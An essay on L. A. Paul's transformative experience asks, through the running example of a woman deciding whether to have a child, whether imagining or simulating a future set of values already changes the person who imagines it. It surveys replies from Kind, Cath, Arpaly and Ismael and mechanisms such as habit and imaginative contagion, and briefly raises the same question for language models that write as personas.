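# Whether imagining or simulating a future set of values already changes the agent who simulates it

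## What does it mean for a preview of new values to change the one who previews them?

Some decisions, such as having a child, converting to a religion or emigrating, can change what a person cares about. People often try to imagine the new life before making such a decision, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has asked whether this way of gathering information is as harmless as it looks. Imagining a set of values from the inside, vividly enough to learn something, might already begin to change the person who imagines it. A similar question comes up for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can write as characters whose values differ from the ones their developers trained them to show.

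Suppose a woman named Ruth is deciding whether to have her first child. She likes her job, travels often and loves her cat. She would be sorry to lose any of this now, but she suspects that she would mind much less as a devoted parent. So she tries to imagine being that parent. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, points out that guides for prospective parents recommend much the same exercise, encouraging readers to picture themselves in five and ten years and to ask whether a baby would make life more meaningful.

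### Value sets and previews

A *value set* is what an agent cares about, including which preferences it wants to have, and how it ranks those things. Ruth ranks her work above domestic life and is glad to be someone who does. Another woman with the same ranking might wish she cared more about domestic life, so her value set would differ from Ruth's.

A *preview* is an attempt to find out, before adopting a set of values, what holding them would be like or lead to. Ruth could preview parenthood by questioning her sister, reading research on parents' happiness or looking after a nephew for the weekend. Paul mentions programmes that offer teenagers a preview by giving them a doll that needs constant attention and wakes three times a night, to convince them that they are not ready for a baby.

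A person can preview new values from the outside. Suppose Ruth reads that new parents travel less, sees that this is true of her closest friends, and concludes that she would probably travel less too. She could reach the same conclusion about a stranger, without feeling anything that a parent feels. In a *first-person simulation*, she represents the parent's perspective from the inside. For example, she imagines hearing the child cough in the next room and no longer hearing the conversation at the table. Paul, in *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), compares this to watching the feed from a camera on a skier's helmet, which shows the slope as the skier sees it.

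Ruth may easily do less than this without noticing, by putting her present self in the parent's house and imagining how she, with her current tastes, would find the broken nights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes projecting one's current self in this way from taking up the future self's perspective and preferences. It borrows the philosopher Velleman's example that picturing what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz is different from imagining being Napoleon as he looks out. Imagining being Napoleon would remove every trace of the person imagining, and the entry adds that this is probably impossible. Ruth still needs to approximate it, because from her present distaste for broken nights she learns only how they look under her current values, which she already knew.

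### Transformative experience

*Transformative experience* (Paul, 2014), which made this problem prominent, argues that people can know very little about their subjective futures when they choose something dramatically new and life-changing. In Paul's strict sense, a *transformative experience* both teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes her core preferences.

Paul bases the teaching part on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul argues that before she leaves the room, Mary has no basis for putting a value on seeing red, because she cannot tell whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul thinks Ruth is in the same position about having her own child. Babysitting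 can teach her how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but it does not bring the hormonal changes of parenthood or the attachment to a child of her own. Her sister's descriptions cannot teach her what having a child is like either, just as no description conveys the taste of Vegemite to someone who has never eaten anything like it.

Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a new experience, but it rarely changes anyone's life, whereas becoming a parent can. Ruth cannot tell beforehand whether she will care less about her career, put the child's welfare above her own, love her partner more or less, or even (Paul's example) still love the cat as much. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul allows that the change can be small if it is central to what the person values.

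Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, describes learning what an experience is like as a cause of the change in values. Once someone knows what it is like, she can represent and simulate it properly, and what she then discovers can shift her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a looser connection, in which the new knowledge and the new values both arise from the same experience, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the order as an open empirical question. If parents' priorities change because they learn what parenthood is like, then a preview good enough to convey that knowledge could change Ruth's. If the change comes mostly from hormones and months of daily care, she can probably imagine parenthood vividly without changing.

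Paul calls the agent before the change the "ex ante self" and the agent after it the "ex post self"; the plainer terms *earlier self* and *later self* mean the same thing. She distinguishes selves by their core preferences, so one person can live through a series of them. Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, separates a change in someone's personality from the existence of a numerically different person, which talk of "becoming a new person" conflates. Only the change in personality matters here. Ruth with a child is still Ruth, though she may rank things in a way that Ruth today would find strange.

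Many philosophers think that Paul draws the line between knowing and not knowing too sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind's argument that a skilled imaginer can scale up from babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have undergone the transformation, so parenthood would no longer be transformative for her. In *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, Ismael (2019) objects to the model itself, arguing that choosing a life has little in common with tasting a new food. Ruth wants to grasp a pattern of emotion and response, seen through a particular history, and Ismael argues that she can partly grasp it through hard imaginative work.

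The critics seem right that such knowledge comes in degrees, at least for something as many-sided as parenthood. That makes Ruth's Sunday exercise more interesting as a possible cause of change. On the strictest reading of Paul's account, no amount of imagining could give her an accurate preview. But if imagining can give her part of a parent's outlook, we need to ask how having that part affects her.

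### The worry

Put as an argument, the worry has three premises:

1. To decide well whether to adopt a value set, an agent needs an accurate preview of holding it.
2. To preview a value set accurately, the agent has to occupy the outlook that goes with it, at least for a while.
3. Occupying an outlook can change how the agent judges.

Conclusion: the judge at the end of the preview may not be the one who set out.

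The need for a preview comes from the ordinary theory of rational choice. For each act, an agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$EV(A) = \sum_o p(o \mid A)\, v(o)$$

She then picks the act with the highest total. Ruth can make reasonable guesses at many of the probabilities, but if her decision depends on what parenthood would be like for her, she lacks $v$. Paul notes that rules for choosing without probabilities do not solve this problem. "Maximin", for instance, tells an agent to pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and Ruth cannot compare worst outcomes without values for them. Crone describes a further difficulty, which concerns time. Ruth's preferences when she decides may differ from her preferences afterwards, so an outcome can score well by one set and badly by the other. Even if she had a value for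 every outcome, it would remain open whether those values should reflect her earlier or her later preferences.

One can deny that a rational choice requires a preview. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. Looking is surely rational, though nobody can say beforehand what it will be like. For choices that may change one's preferences, Pettigrew similarly proposes gathering data on how other people's preferences shifted and weighting the possible later preferences by how likely they are. Paul replies that such a chooser no longer decides on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires the agent to assign the value herself. Neither side seems to me to have a decisive answer, which limits the reach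 of the argument that a preview is needed.

 The demand for a preview binds only people who insist on valuing the outcome for themselves, from the inside. Ruth is one of them.

An accurate preview may require occupying the outlook because, as Paul argues, simulating someone's perspective gives abilities that reports about them do not, above all the ability to forecast what they would prefer in situations nobody has asked them about. Ruth's sister can tell her that children come first, but may never have said what she would do if a school play fell on the day of a job interview. Ruth might work that out if she can think like a parent. Cappelen and Dever, in *Empathy and transformative experience without the first person point of view*, dispute the importance of the inside view and conclude that one can account for empathy without appeal to a first-person standpoint. If they are right, Ruth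 might get an accurate preview without stepping into the outlook, and the argument would not get past this step.

The remaining premise is that occupying an outlook can change how one judges. Paul calls a change in how one judges evidence or values *mental corruption* if one's earlier self would reject it. She illustrates this with a retelling of Ulysses and the Sirens in which even accurately imagining the song would change him permanently. An invented case can show that such a change is conceivable, but finding out how often imagining changes real people this way, and by how much, requires experiments.

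### Four things that "change" can mean

During her hour on Sunday, Ruth imagines a feverish child and feels real alarm. The trip to Lisbon she has been planning now seems trivial. Then the phone rings, the alarm fades, and the trip appeals to her as much as before. The change here is a state that ends with the simulation.

*Carry-over* is a change that remains after the simulation ends. On Monday Ruth might still feel tender, remember an image of the sickroom, have a new belief about why her sister cancels dinners, or be slightly less enthusiastic about Lisbon. She needs some carry-over, since a preview that left her with no memory or new belief would have taught her nothing.

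A lasting change in dispositions is a deeper form of carry-over. Months later Ruth turns down a posting abroad without much of a struggle, and arguments for a settled life persuade her more easily than they used to. She may not have noticed the shift, and it need not have happened on any one Sunday. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods. Their argument does not settle whether repeated imagining can build up in the same way.

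Endorsement is different again. Ruth endorses a parent's values when she approves of them on reflection and wants them to be hers. She could do this without changing her habits. For example, she might decide that devoted parenthood is a fine way to live and still feel dismayed when she sees a pram. She could also long for a child and wish that the longing would stop.

Previewing new values is a worry only if it changes how Ruth weighs things, the change is still there when she decides, and her earlier self would reject it. A state that ends with the simulation is not enough if she waits for it to end, but it is enough if she orders a cot while still in it. A mood that lingers into Monday can distort a decision made that day, but she can put the decision off for a week. A lasting change in her dispositions is the serious case because waiting does not bring back her old way of judging.

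Ruth would have changed even if she regretted her new priorities. Endorsing them makes the change harder to detect, because she will then probably describe the experience as having learned something. Paul observes that the later self's testimony is not independent of the way she has changed. Ruth's gladness about the change is therefore weak evidence that the preview left her judgement sound.

### The same question for language models

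A language model is a program that produces text by continuing a given text. The text it is currently reading is its *context*. From the context it computes *activations*, internal numbers that shape what it writes next. Its *weights* are the lasting parameters that training sets. A *persona* is a character that the model writes as, with a recognisable outlook and manner, and the *Assistant* is the default persona that developers train a chat model to present. When a user asks the model to write as a miser, it has to produce judgements that a miser would make and the Assistant would not. This is similar enough to Ruth's Sunday exercise to raise the same question, whether or not the model experiences anything. Do its judgements change only while it writes as the miser, or does some difference remain afterwards in the context, the activations or the weights?

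## Why might a preview be either uninformative or already a transformation?

The idea that an accurate preview could change someone comes from Paul's *The Paradox of Empathy*, which is mainly about understanding other people. Paul starts from the familiar view that an open-minded person examines possible evidence before deciding whether it threatens her beliefs, and accepts that she may have to change her mind. Paul argues that some evidence is risky to examine because examining it properly could cause mental corruption.

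### Why open-mindedness leads to simulation

Suppose Ruth's sister tells her that nothing she did before having children mattered as much as they do. Ruth finds this hard to believe and slightly insulting. If she is open-minded, she will neither write it off as the kind of thing parents say nor accept it on trust. She will set her own view aside for a while and try to find out whether her sister's experience bears the remark out. Paul's argument then runs roughly as follows:

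1. Someone who is committed to the truth should assess testimony that goes against her beliefs.
2. To assess testimony about what a life is like, she has to compare it with that life as the speaker experiences it.
3. If she has never had such experiences, she has to represent them in imagination, and the comparison is fair only if she represents them accurately.
4. The natural way to represent them accurately is to simulate the speaker's perspective from the inside.

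Paul calls such a simulation taking the other person's "epistemic stance". She borrows a description of it from the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to compare how much satisfaction different people would get from various outcomes. Harsanyi thought we do this by asking what we would prefer if we had the other person's tastes, education and cultural values as well as their circumstances. Paul's example is an Israeli who finds Palestinian beliefs about the West Bank alien. By taking a Palestinian's stance, the Israeli might learn what his life is like and what he cares about, and then change her mind about some Israeli policies. So far, the simulation has changed her mind only in the way good evidence should.

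Paul adds a moral reason for the same exercise. People with power over others make better decisions if they understand the lives they are deciding about. To judge a criminal fairly, we need to know what he understood and what he was capable of, and Paul thinks we should try to find out even when we despise him. We can understand a criminal's violent childhood and still think he deserves punishment.

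The claim that an accurate preview requires simulation is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Ruth could test some of what her sister says by watching what her sister gives up for the children. That would tell Ruth a good deal about her sister's priorities, though less about what it is like to have them.

### The altered story of Ulysses

People sometimes have good reason to avoid an experience, even though refusing to look at evidence is usually a fault. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed Ulysses, who longs to hear the Sirens even though their song will temporarily drive him mad and make him give orders that would kill everyone on board. He blocks his crew's ears and has himself tied to the mast, and he recovers once the ship has passed the island. Paul's everyday parallel is someone who keeps ice cream out of the house because she can't resist it.

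The ice cream lover knows what the temptation does to her and disapproves of it. She wants the ice cream, but she also has preferences about her preferences, and she would rather not give in to this one. Paul calls the preferences at the top of this ordering *highest-order preferences*. Keeping ice cream out of the house serves them, and they survive a lapse, since the next morning she still wishes she had not eaten the whole tub.

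In Paul's altered version of the story, the song permanently changes its listeners, including their highest-order preferences. Those who have heard it praise the change, while those who have not call it damage. Nobody can act as a neutral judge, because nobody can know the song without being changed by it.

This Ulysses cannot treat the song as he would treat ice cream, because he does not know whether it is bad for him. He will miss something very valuable by staying away if the listeners are right, but if they are wrong, hearing the song will spoil his judgement, and he will probably never notice, because he would need that same judgement to do so. One of the preferences at stake may be his wish to go on reasoning about evidence as he does now.

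Paul argues that it would not help Ulysses to stay out of earshot and imagine the song. He has never heard anything like it, so he can learn very little from the word "beautiful", and to assess the listeners' praise he has to imagine the song accurately. An inaccurate simulation would only teach him about some other song. But simulating the song accurately would in effect be hearing it, which is the experience that changed the listeners, so it would change him too.

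A song suits this argument unusually well because a tune imagined accurately has the same notes in the same order as one heard aloud, so it could plausibly have the same effect. Imagining a child does not supply a child, and if hormones and daily care cause most of the change in a parent, a simulation of parenthood leaves out the main causes.

Paul's argument applies equally when the alien outlook is one that a person might come to have herself. Ruth seems worse placed with her later self than with her sister. A small shift in her values from simulating her sister may leave her with a kinder opinion of her sister, whereas a small shift from simulating her later self is likely to favour one of the two options she is choosing between. She has no reason to simulate the childless life as well, because she is already living it.

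### The epistemic and the moral paradox

Paul draws two paradoxes from this. In the epistemic paradox, Ruth's commitment to truth gives her a reason to take a parent's stance, because this is how she can assess what parents say. It also gives her a reason not to, because she needs to protect her ability to assess anything. She looks closed-minded if she refuses, but if she goes ahead, she may find the testimony convincing whether or not it deserves belief.

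The moral paradox has the same structure. We ought to try to understand people whose values we find abhorrent, but understanding them accurately might lead us to share some of those values, which would make us worse by our present standards. For example, a juror might try to understand a racist defendant's contempt from his point of view, so that she can judge him fairly, and come to share a little of it.

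Two good aims often conflict, and we do not usually call that a paradox. A doctor, for example, should visit patients but also avoid catching their illnesses. The juror's case differs because a doctor who falls ill still wants to be well, while a juror changed by the outlook she simulates may no longer see anything wrong with herself. But the conflict is only as serious as the risk of such a change. If people can simulate an outlook accurately and then set it aside, the juror should go ahead with the preview.

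### The accuracy dilemma

Paul's 2014 claim that nobody can accurately imagine a radically new kind of experience before having it makes the danger to Ulysses hard to understand. He could try as hard as he liked and would only ever imagine the wrong song, so he would be perfectly safe. The two claims are still consistent, because the later one is conditional: if someone did manage to simulate such an experience accurately, that simulation would itself count as her first experience of the kind. Taken together, they present anyone who wants a preview with a dilemma:

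- An inaccurate preview leaves her as she was, but it teaches her little about the values she is considering.
- An accurate preview teaches her what she wanted to know, but it exposes her to whatever changes the people who hold those values.

*Exposure* here means contact with the part of an experience that changes people. Someone can be exposed without changing, just as someone can sit next to a person with a cold and not catch it.

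Ruth also has trouble telling which kind of preview she has had. Until she is a parent, she has no experience of her own to check it against, and a vivid but mistaken preview may feel just as convincing as one that happens to be accurate.

Philosophers who reject Paul's 2014 claim usually welcome the conclusion that imagination can inform big choices. But their arguments may also imply that imagining a new outlook is more likely to change the person doing it. If imagination can convey more of that outlook than Paul allowed, it can also expose people to more of whatever changes them.

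### How far imagination can reach

In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) describes *imaginative scaffolding*, in which a person imagines an experience she has never had by adding to, subtracting from and modifying experiences she has had. A hiker can imagine a desert trail she has never walked if she knows other trails nearby and has seen pictures of an oasis. The philosopher Thomas Nagel denied that anyone could imagine a bat's experience this way, because human experience offers too little to start from. Kind thinks parental love is more like the trail, because Ruth can build on having loved her parents, her friends and her cat.

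Kind also argues that imagining is a skill and that people give up on it too soon. Most prospective parents spend only a few minutes trying to imagine parental love before deciding that they can't. Skilled imaginers can do far more than most people would guess. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, for example, tested cattle-handling equipment in her imagination, with different breeds and in different weather, and it worked as she had predicted even though the handlers had doubted her plans. Kind reports that a few people in her audiences had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children, and that they all said they had got it more or less right.

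Those reports are weak evidence because they come from parents remembering what they once imagined, and parenthood may have changed both their memories and their standards for judging whether they had imagined it accurately. Unlike Grandin, who could check her predictions against real cattle, Ruth can check hers only by having a child.

Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, challenges Paul's argument without relying on people with exceptional imaginations. He reconstructs the argument from two premises: you can know what being a parent is like only if you have been one, and you can judge even roughly how good it would be only if you know what it is like. He then points out that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in grades. Someone who has been to war has *gold* knowledge of it, while someone who has only read about it has *bronze* knowledge.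 An ambulance officer who reads a veteran's book and recognises the shock and terrible injuries from her own work has *silver* knowledge, because she can connect the descriptions to something she has felt.

Cath's *equivocation objection* is that Paul's argument looks sound only because the word "know" changes its meaning between the premises. If "know" means gold knowledge, it is trivially true that only parents have it, but then we need an argument that even a rough judgement of value requires gold. If silver or bronze is enough for a rough judgement, non-parents can have that too, and the premise that only parents know is false.

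Cath supports this with what he calls the *modelling argument*. Paul accepts that a woman who has often been on holiday to Skye can decide whether to go again by imagining another visit. Yet the Skye she imagines has much less detail than the real place. A parent of an eight-year-old who tries to recall the first weeks with a newborn has a similarly incomplete picture. Cath argues that if imperfect models built from memory are good enough for judging value, then in principle imperfect models built from similar experiences could be too. He allows exceptions for radically new sensations. For example, a saxophonist who has been blind from birth probably has too little to build on to imagine seeing.

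Paul's defender can reply that two imperfect models can still differ a great deal. The parent's memory came from a real newborn, so it may be vague about details but right about what mattered most. Ruth's model might lack the feeling that makes parenthood worthwhile. Cath answers that even the distinctive feelings of a parent share a lot with other kinds of love and concern. This seems a good answer to the charge that Ruth can know nothing, but it leaves open how accurate her model is.

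Ismael explains why getting close may take a long time. What a day is like for someone depends on the history behind it, and she compares a day taken out of its life to a note taken out of its melody. She thinks people can educate their imagination by reading novels, travelling, or living through a friend's cancer or their parents' ageing. This is likely to change them. If Ruth spends five years learning to imagine family life well, she will have changed by the time she completes the preview, even if no single evening of imagining did much to her. This does not trouble Ismael, who thinks that living authentically means staying open to unplanned change, but her view will be less comforting to someone who wants to know beforehand which of her values are at risk.

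Arpaly, in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, is much more pessimistic. She thinks our imagination is weak and that we trust it anyway. People warn an academic that he will do no research in the first months with a baby, but he does not take them seriously because he can picture himself working while it sleeps. Other people's lives are also full of small facts that make sense once we hear them but that we would be unlikely to think of ourselves. Arpaly, for instance, had not realized that a child might fail a course because her parents cannot afford crayons.

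Arpaly thinks that desires we do not have are among the hardest things to imagine, because a desire affects what a person notices, remembers and learns. She loves owls, so she notices that the word "knowledge" contains the word "owl". Someone who only imagined loving owls would probably miss it. In a room that looks boring to Arpaly, a parent sees a dozen ways for a child to get hurt. She can know that parents see such dangers without being able to guess what the dangers are.

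This gives the accuracy dilemma a firmer basis than the Ulysses story does. Ruth partly wants to preview a way of noticing things, and on Arpaly's account a person usually notices those things only if she has the desire. If Ruth merely imagines wanting what a parent wants, she will miss much of what a parent notices, and if she starts to notice it, she has probably begun to want what a parent wants. Most previews would then be safe but fairly uninformative, and the few very informative ones would already involve some change in the person.

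Arpaly allows for exceptions. She thinks an outstanding book can bring us closer to other lives. Nabokov was neither absent-minded nor clumsy, but he portrayed his absent-minded bumbler Pnin so well that Arpaly, who describes herself as both, recognised Pnin's inner life. Writing the novel does not seem to have made Nabokov more like Pnin. The case is only suggestive, because absent-mindedness is not quite a set of values, but it makes the link between having a trait and imagining it well look looser than it does in the owl example.

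### Whether knowing an outlook means catching it

Kind asks whether someone who has never been in love, but learns through imagination what it is like, produces the same feeling that lovers have. She does not try to answer. Many people find the idea implausible, and Kind says she does not know what might happen instead. The answer matters a great deal for exposure. If imagining produces the feeling itself, then on a good Sunday Ruth really feels a parent's love, though for a child who does not exist. If it produces a weaker, related feeling, or only an ability to recognise the feeling when it comes, she could learn a lot while staying fairly safe.

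The philosopher David Lewis, whose view Paul develops, held that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to imagine, recognise and recall it. A person can have these abilities but seldom use them, or use them without approving of what she imagines, as when an ex-smoker recalls the pleasure of smoking and is glad she stopped. So on Lewis's account, a person can know what an outlook is like without adopting it, and a preview is dangerous only if something else causes her to go from knowing the outlook to holding its values.

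In Cath's view, imagining an experience counts as simulating it partly because the two share some felt properties. Ruth's simulation might share a parent's tiredness and worry but not the devotion. If she can learn most of what she needs to know from the worry, and devotion is what changes people, this partial preview could be both useful and safe. But if devotion is both what she most needs to know about and what changes people, she will learn little of importance from a preview that leaves it out, and a preview that includes it will expose her to the change. Parenthood may well be the second kind of case, since parents often say that their love for the child is both the best part and the part that changed them.

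Ruth's sister put her work first for ten years, so she has gold knowledge of that outlook. She can simulate it accurately whenever she likes, yet she still puts her children first. If accurately simulating an outlook were enough to make someone adopt it, she would go back to putting work first every time she remembered those years. Paul can reasonably reply that only the first encounter with an outlook transforms someone, and that this one is no longer new to her. But that reply makes the danger depend on novelty as well as accuracy, and Paul would still need to explain why a first simulation transforms someone when later ones do not.

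Ismael uses Iago, the villain of *Othello*, to show that a good imagination can make bad people more dangerous. His remarkable insight into other people makes him a better manipulator without softening his aims. But he also illustrates how someone might understand an outlook accurately without being drawn to it. Perhaps he isn't drawn to Othello's trust because he never imagines it as something he might want for himself. Ruth cannot easily do the same, since she is trying to find out whether to want what a parent wants.

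### How accurate a preview needs to be

Ruth does not need to know exactly how good parenthood would be. She needs to know whether it would be better than her present life, and for that a rough idea may be enough. Let $d$ stand for how much better parenthood would be for her, judged by her present standards, with a negative number if it would be worse. Her preview gives her an estimate:

$$\hat{d} = d + e + s$$

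Here $e$ is the error that comes from imagining parenthood inaccurately, and $s$ is the shift that comes from the preview having already changed her standards. The estimate will point in the right direction as long as

$$|e + s| < |d|$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that parenthood would be 30 points better for Ruth. Even if she misjudges this by 20 points and her values shift by 5, she gets the right answer. Now suppose it would be 4 points worse. She could imagine it perfectly and still wrongly conclude that she should have a child, because imagining it shifted her values 5 points in its favour. So if one option is much better, a rough preview is good enough, and a small shift will not mislead her about this decision. If the options are close, she needs an accurate preview, and even then a small shift can change her choice.

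This simplification assumes that Ruth's present standards are the right ones to judge by, which she may come to dispute. It also treats the error and the shift as separate, although working harder to reduce the error might increase the shift. Ruth sees only the total, so she cannot tell how much of her new enthusiasm comes from a mistake and how much from a change in her standards. Even when a shift is too small to affect this decision, she carries it into later ones.

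If Ruth relies less on her own imagination, it doesn't need to be as accurate. Arpaly points out that some people without vivid imaginations do well because they are humble about their ability to imagine. When a friend with depression describes feeling terrible, they believe it, even though they cannot imagine feeling that way. Ruth could treat her sister's reports in the same way. She would then learn many facts about a parent's life with little risk of being changed, though she would not be valuing that life from the inside.

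### How an inaccurate preview can still change someone

The dilemma also assumes that an inaccurate preview is safe, but inaccurate previews can change people too. The assumption seems true in the story because only the real song can change Ulysses. Suppose, however, that Ruth imagines a baby who sleeps through the night and long afternoons in the park. The picture is badly wrong, yet it could give her a longing for children that she did not have before.

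An inaccurate preview can also change a person by strengthening the values she already has instead. Arpaly uses the term *runaway simulation* for cases where someone assumes that others would feel as she does, and the assumption hardens into a belief that evidence cannot shift. For years, Arpaly herself could not believe anyone who claimed to feel full after a salad. People can make the same mistake about their later selves, as when a hungry shopper buys far too much food for later in the week. Ruth might imagine reading the same picture book aloud for the fortieth time in a weekend, feel what she would feel about it now, and become surer that she does not want children. She would have little reason to suspect that the preview had changed her, since nothing about her would seem new.

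Ismael thinks that reflection alone can alter someone's values in complicated ways, and that how much a person changes is not proportional to how new the experience is. Her example comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother considers her son's fiancée undignified and uncouth. She sets aside her disappointed expectations, makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her as fresh and spontaneous. In Murdoch's telling, the mother comes to see more truly, but a mother who had merely talked herself into a flattering picture might describe her change in much the same words.

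If Ismael is right, making a preview less accurate does not reliably make it safer. An inaccurate preview that happens to show Ruth something she already half wants could change her more than an accurate one that doesn't appeal to her. But Ismael offers no measurements, and psychologists would have to find out how often such changes happen.

### Whether the inside view is necessary

Cappelen and Dever hold that empathy needs no first-person point of view, so they would reject an earlier step of the argument, the one that requires simulation. They wrote before *The Paradox of Empathy* appeared, in reply to a 2017 paper in which Paul held that people can empathize, and theorists can explain empathy, only by appeal to that point of view.

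Whether their view would protect Ruth depends on what she leaves out. Langton (2019), in *Empathy and First-Personal Imagining*, argues that we usually do two distinct things together when we imagine a brother on the rack, an example from Adam Smith. We imagine being him, which involves a thought with the word "I", and we imagine what the pain feels like. Cath makes a similar distinction and notes that Cappelen and Dever criticise the idea that thoughts involving "I" are special. If that criticism succeeds, Ruth can drop the thought that she is the parent she imagines. But she may still have to imagine how the parent's love feels, and in Paul's argument that feeling seems to cause the change. On this reading, their reply removes less of the danger than it first appears to.

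Ratcliffe, in *Empathy without Simulation*, goes further and rejects the view that we understand another person's experience mainly by replicating it in ourselves. He starts from how people describe empathy in clinical practice. If he is right, a doctor could accurately understand a patient's despair without reproducing it or being exposed to it. That would let Ruth avoid the dilemma when she tries to understand her sister, who can correct her mistakes. It is less clear that it helps her understand her own later self, because she can't yet talk to that person.

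Webb and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Unbound Odysseus*, approach the paradox through psychoanalysis and human development. They find two attitudes to transformation in Paul's work. One is an anxiety about losing oneself, which can make closed-mindedness look rational. The other is an openness to discovery that needs, in Paul's words, "a sense of playfulness and optimism". They describe four positions from which a person can relate to others and come to know them, and suggest that this kind of developmental view might dissolve the paradox of both wanting and fearing to change. This could explain why Ruth dreads an exercise that a friend of hers would merely find interesting, but it does not show that she is wrong to dread it. The song would change a relaxed Ulysses as thoroughly as an anxious one, unless his attitude affects what it can do to him.

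## How could imagining a value turn into holding it?

If Ruth's Sunday previews change her, some process must turn imagining a parent's outlook into having it. Plato thought habit could do this. More recent philosophers have described imaginings that affect people without any practice, and works of art that make people want a life they used to reject. Ruth would need different precautions depending on which of these processes changes her.

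### Habit

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians, the soldiers of his ideal city, should imitate only people who are courageous, temperate, holy and free. Owl Eyes' *Introduction and Analysis* of the dialogue lists the parts he rules out, which include cowards, drunkards, bullies, blacksmiths and neighing horses. Socrates argues that imitations begun in youth and continued far into life "grow into habits and become a second nature", and affect the mind as well as the body and the voice.

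A guardian who plays a coward practises trembling, pleading and looking for a way out. After enough repetition he may do the same in a real battle, even if he still thinks cowardice shameful. *Wisdom, Virtue and Education in Plato's Republic* (Jonas, 2023) reports that recent scholars think Plato considers habit and practice essential to developing virtues. The exception is wisdom, which Plato says does not require habituation. This suggests that habit would change what attracts and repels Ruth before it changed her considered opinions. She might find herself lingering over children's shoes while still believing that Lisbon matters more.

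An hour on a Sunday is very little practice by Plato's standards, so Ruth may not imagine parenthood often enough to take on a parent's values. Plato also prefers describing to acting. His good man would be ashamed to play an inferior part, so he tells the audience what the coward did and seldom speaks in the coward's voice. That is close to advising Ruth to preview parenthood from the outside. A guardian loses nothing by following this advice, because he doesn't need to find out what cowardice is like, but Ruth would lose the information she wanted.

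In the translation on Perseids, Plato says that the more debased a speaker is, the more readily he will imitate anything, even pulleys and barking dogs. This makes his own claim harder to test. If people with worse characters choose worse roles, those who play villains might behave badly even if the roles didn't cause it. Plato is also thinking of performers who use their voices and bodies, while Ruth sits silently on her sofa, and it is not obvious that silent imagining counts as practice.

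### Contagion

There is some reason to think imagining can have effects of its own. In *Imaginative Contagion*, Gendler (2006) collects cases in which merely imagining or pretending something has effects that we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. She calls this *imaginative contagion* and suggests that it is more common than people have recognised. Some of her examples involve motor imagery, which means imagining a movement without making it. A familiar case would be a pianist who rehearses a passage in her head and then plays it better. Other examples involve emotions about fiction, as when someone weeps at *King Lear* while knowing that nobody on the stage has died.

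Gendler also draws on research into social priming, which tests whether reminding people of a situation or a type of person changes how they behave. Several famous priming results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments, so this part of her case now looks weaker than the rest. Psychologists have separately asked whether a more worrying kind of contagion occurs, in which people who simulate someone else begin to confuse that person's traits with their own.

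Contagion needs neither practice nor approval. One vivid image of a feverish child was enough to alarm Ruth, and contagion may affect her beliefs too. In *Belief and pretense*, a reply to Gendler, Blaauw (2006) describes contagion as imagining that has consequences like those of belief, and argues that this bears on what belief-forming mechanisms we have. Suppose Ruth keeps picturing herself at seventy, regretting that she never had children. She may come to think the regret more likely, even though she has no new evidence for it. Her values would be the same, but she would be using a higher probability of regret in her decision.

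Contagion explains well why Ruth's feelings change while she is imagining, but those feelings may not last. Most people who weep at *King Lear* have recovered an hour later. To explain a lasting change in her core preferences, we would need to add something, such as many repetitions or a strong memory.

Knowing that we are imagining can limit contagion. Olivia Bailey (2021), in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?*, gives the example of an observer who empathises with a mother whose child has just died. In Bailey's view, the observer really feels grief, but she does not wail or tear her clothes because she remains aware that her grief is directed at a thought and that her own child is alive.

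### Losing an inhibition

That check may not always work. Adam Morton (2011), in *Empathy for the Devil*, describes how empathy with a violent act might draw someone into it. He begins with a harmless case, a frightened woman on a high diving board who wants both to dive and to climb back down. If she dives, her desires and beliefs explain why. But she also had strong motives for climbing down, so we may still wonder how she managed to dive. Morton thinks empathy helps answer this question, because an observer who imagines how her fear feels and how the water far below looks from the end of the board can understand how she got herself to jump.

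Decency is a similar barrier to violence. Morton hypothesises that this barrier also makes it hard for decent people to empathise with those who commit atrocities, so anyone who does empathise has to get past it in imagination. He invents a married couple to show what can happen then. The husband, who has a violent temper, attacks a slow, well-groomed co-worker. His wife, who is bringing them lunch and hoping for a quiet day, is taken aback. But she has years of practice at following her husband's point of view, and she quickly sees how the man's neat appearance and slow work combined to provoke him. Once she can understand the assault in this way, the same emotion moves her to grab the man by his tie so that her husband can hit him.

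She need not have started to value violence, and she would probably still prefer a husband who kept his temper. But she can now do something she could not have brought herself to do a few minutes earlier. Something similar but much milder could happen to Ruth. Her sister gave up a career she had put first for ten years, and Ruth has never understood how she could bear to. If Ruth manages to imagine how her sister could, resigning might begin to seem possible for her too, even if she ranks her work as highly as before.

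Morton invented the couple, so the example shows only that we find this sequence of events believable. The wife was also standing next to the fight. Ruth has months to reconsider before she hands in her notice, and an inhibition may well return in that time.

### Attraction

Unlike these routes, the one described in Aumann's *Art and Transformation* (2022) requires Ruth to see something good in the new life. Aumann asks what could motivate someone to undergo a transformation in Paul's sense, and identifies two obstacles. The new life is unfamiliar, so it is hard to picture. It also involves preferences the person does not have yet, so even a clear picture may not appeal to them. Aumann argues that art can help with both by guiding the person's imagination and attracting them to values they currently reject.

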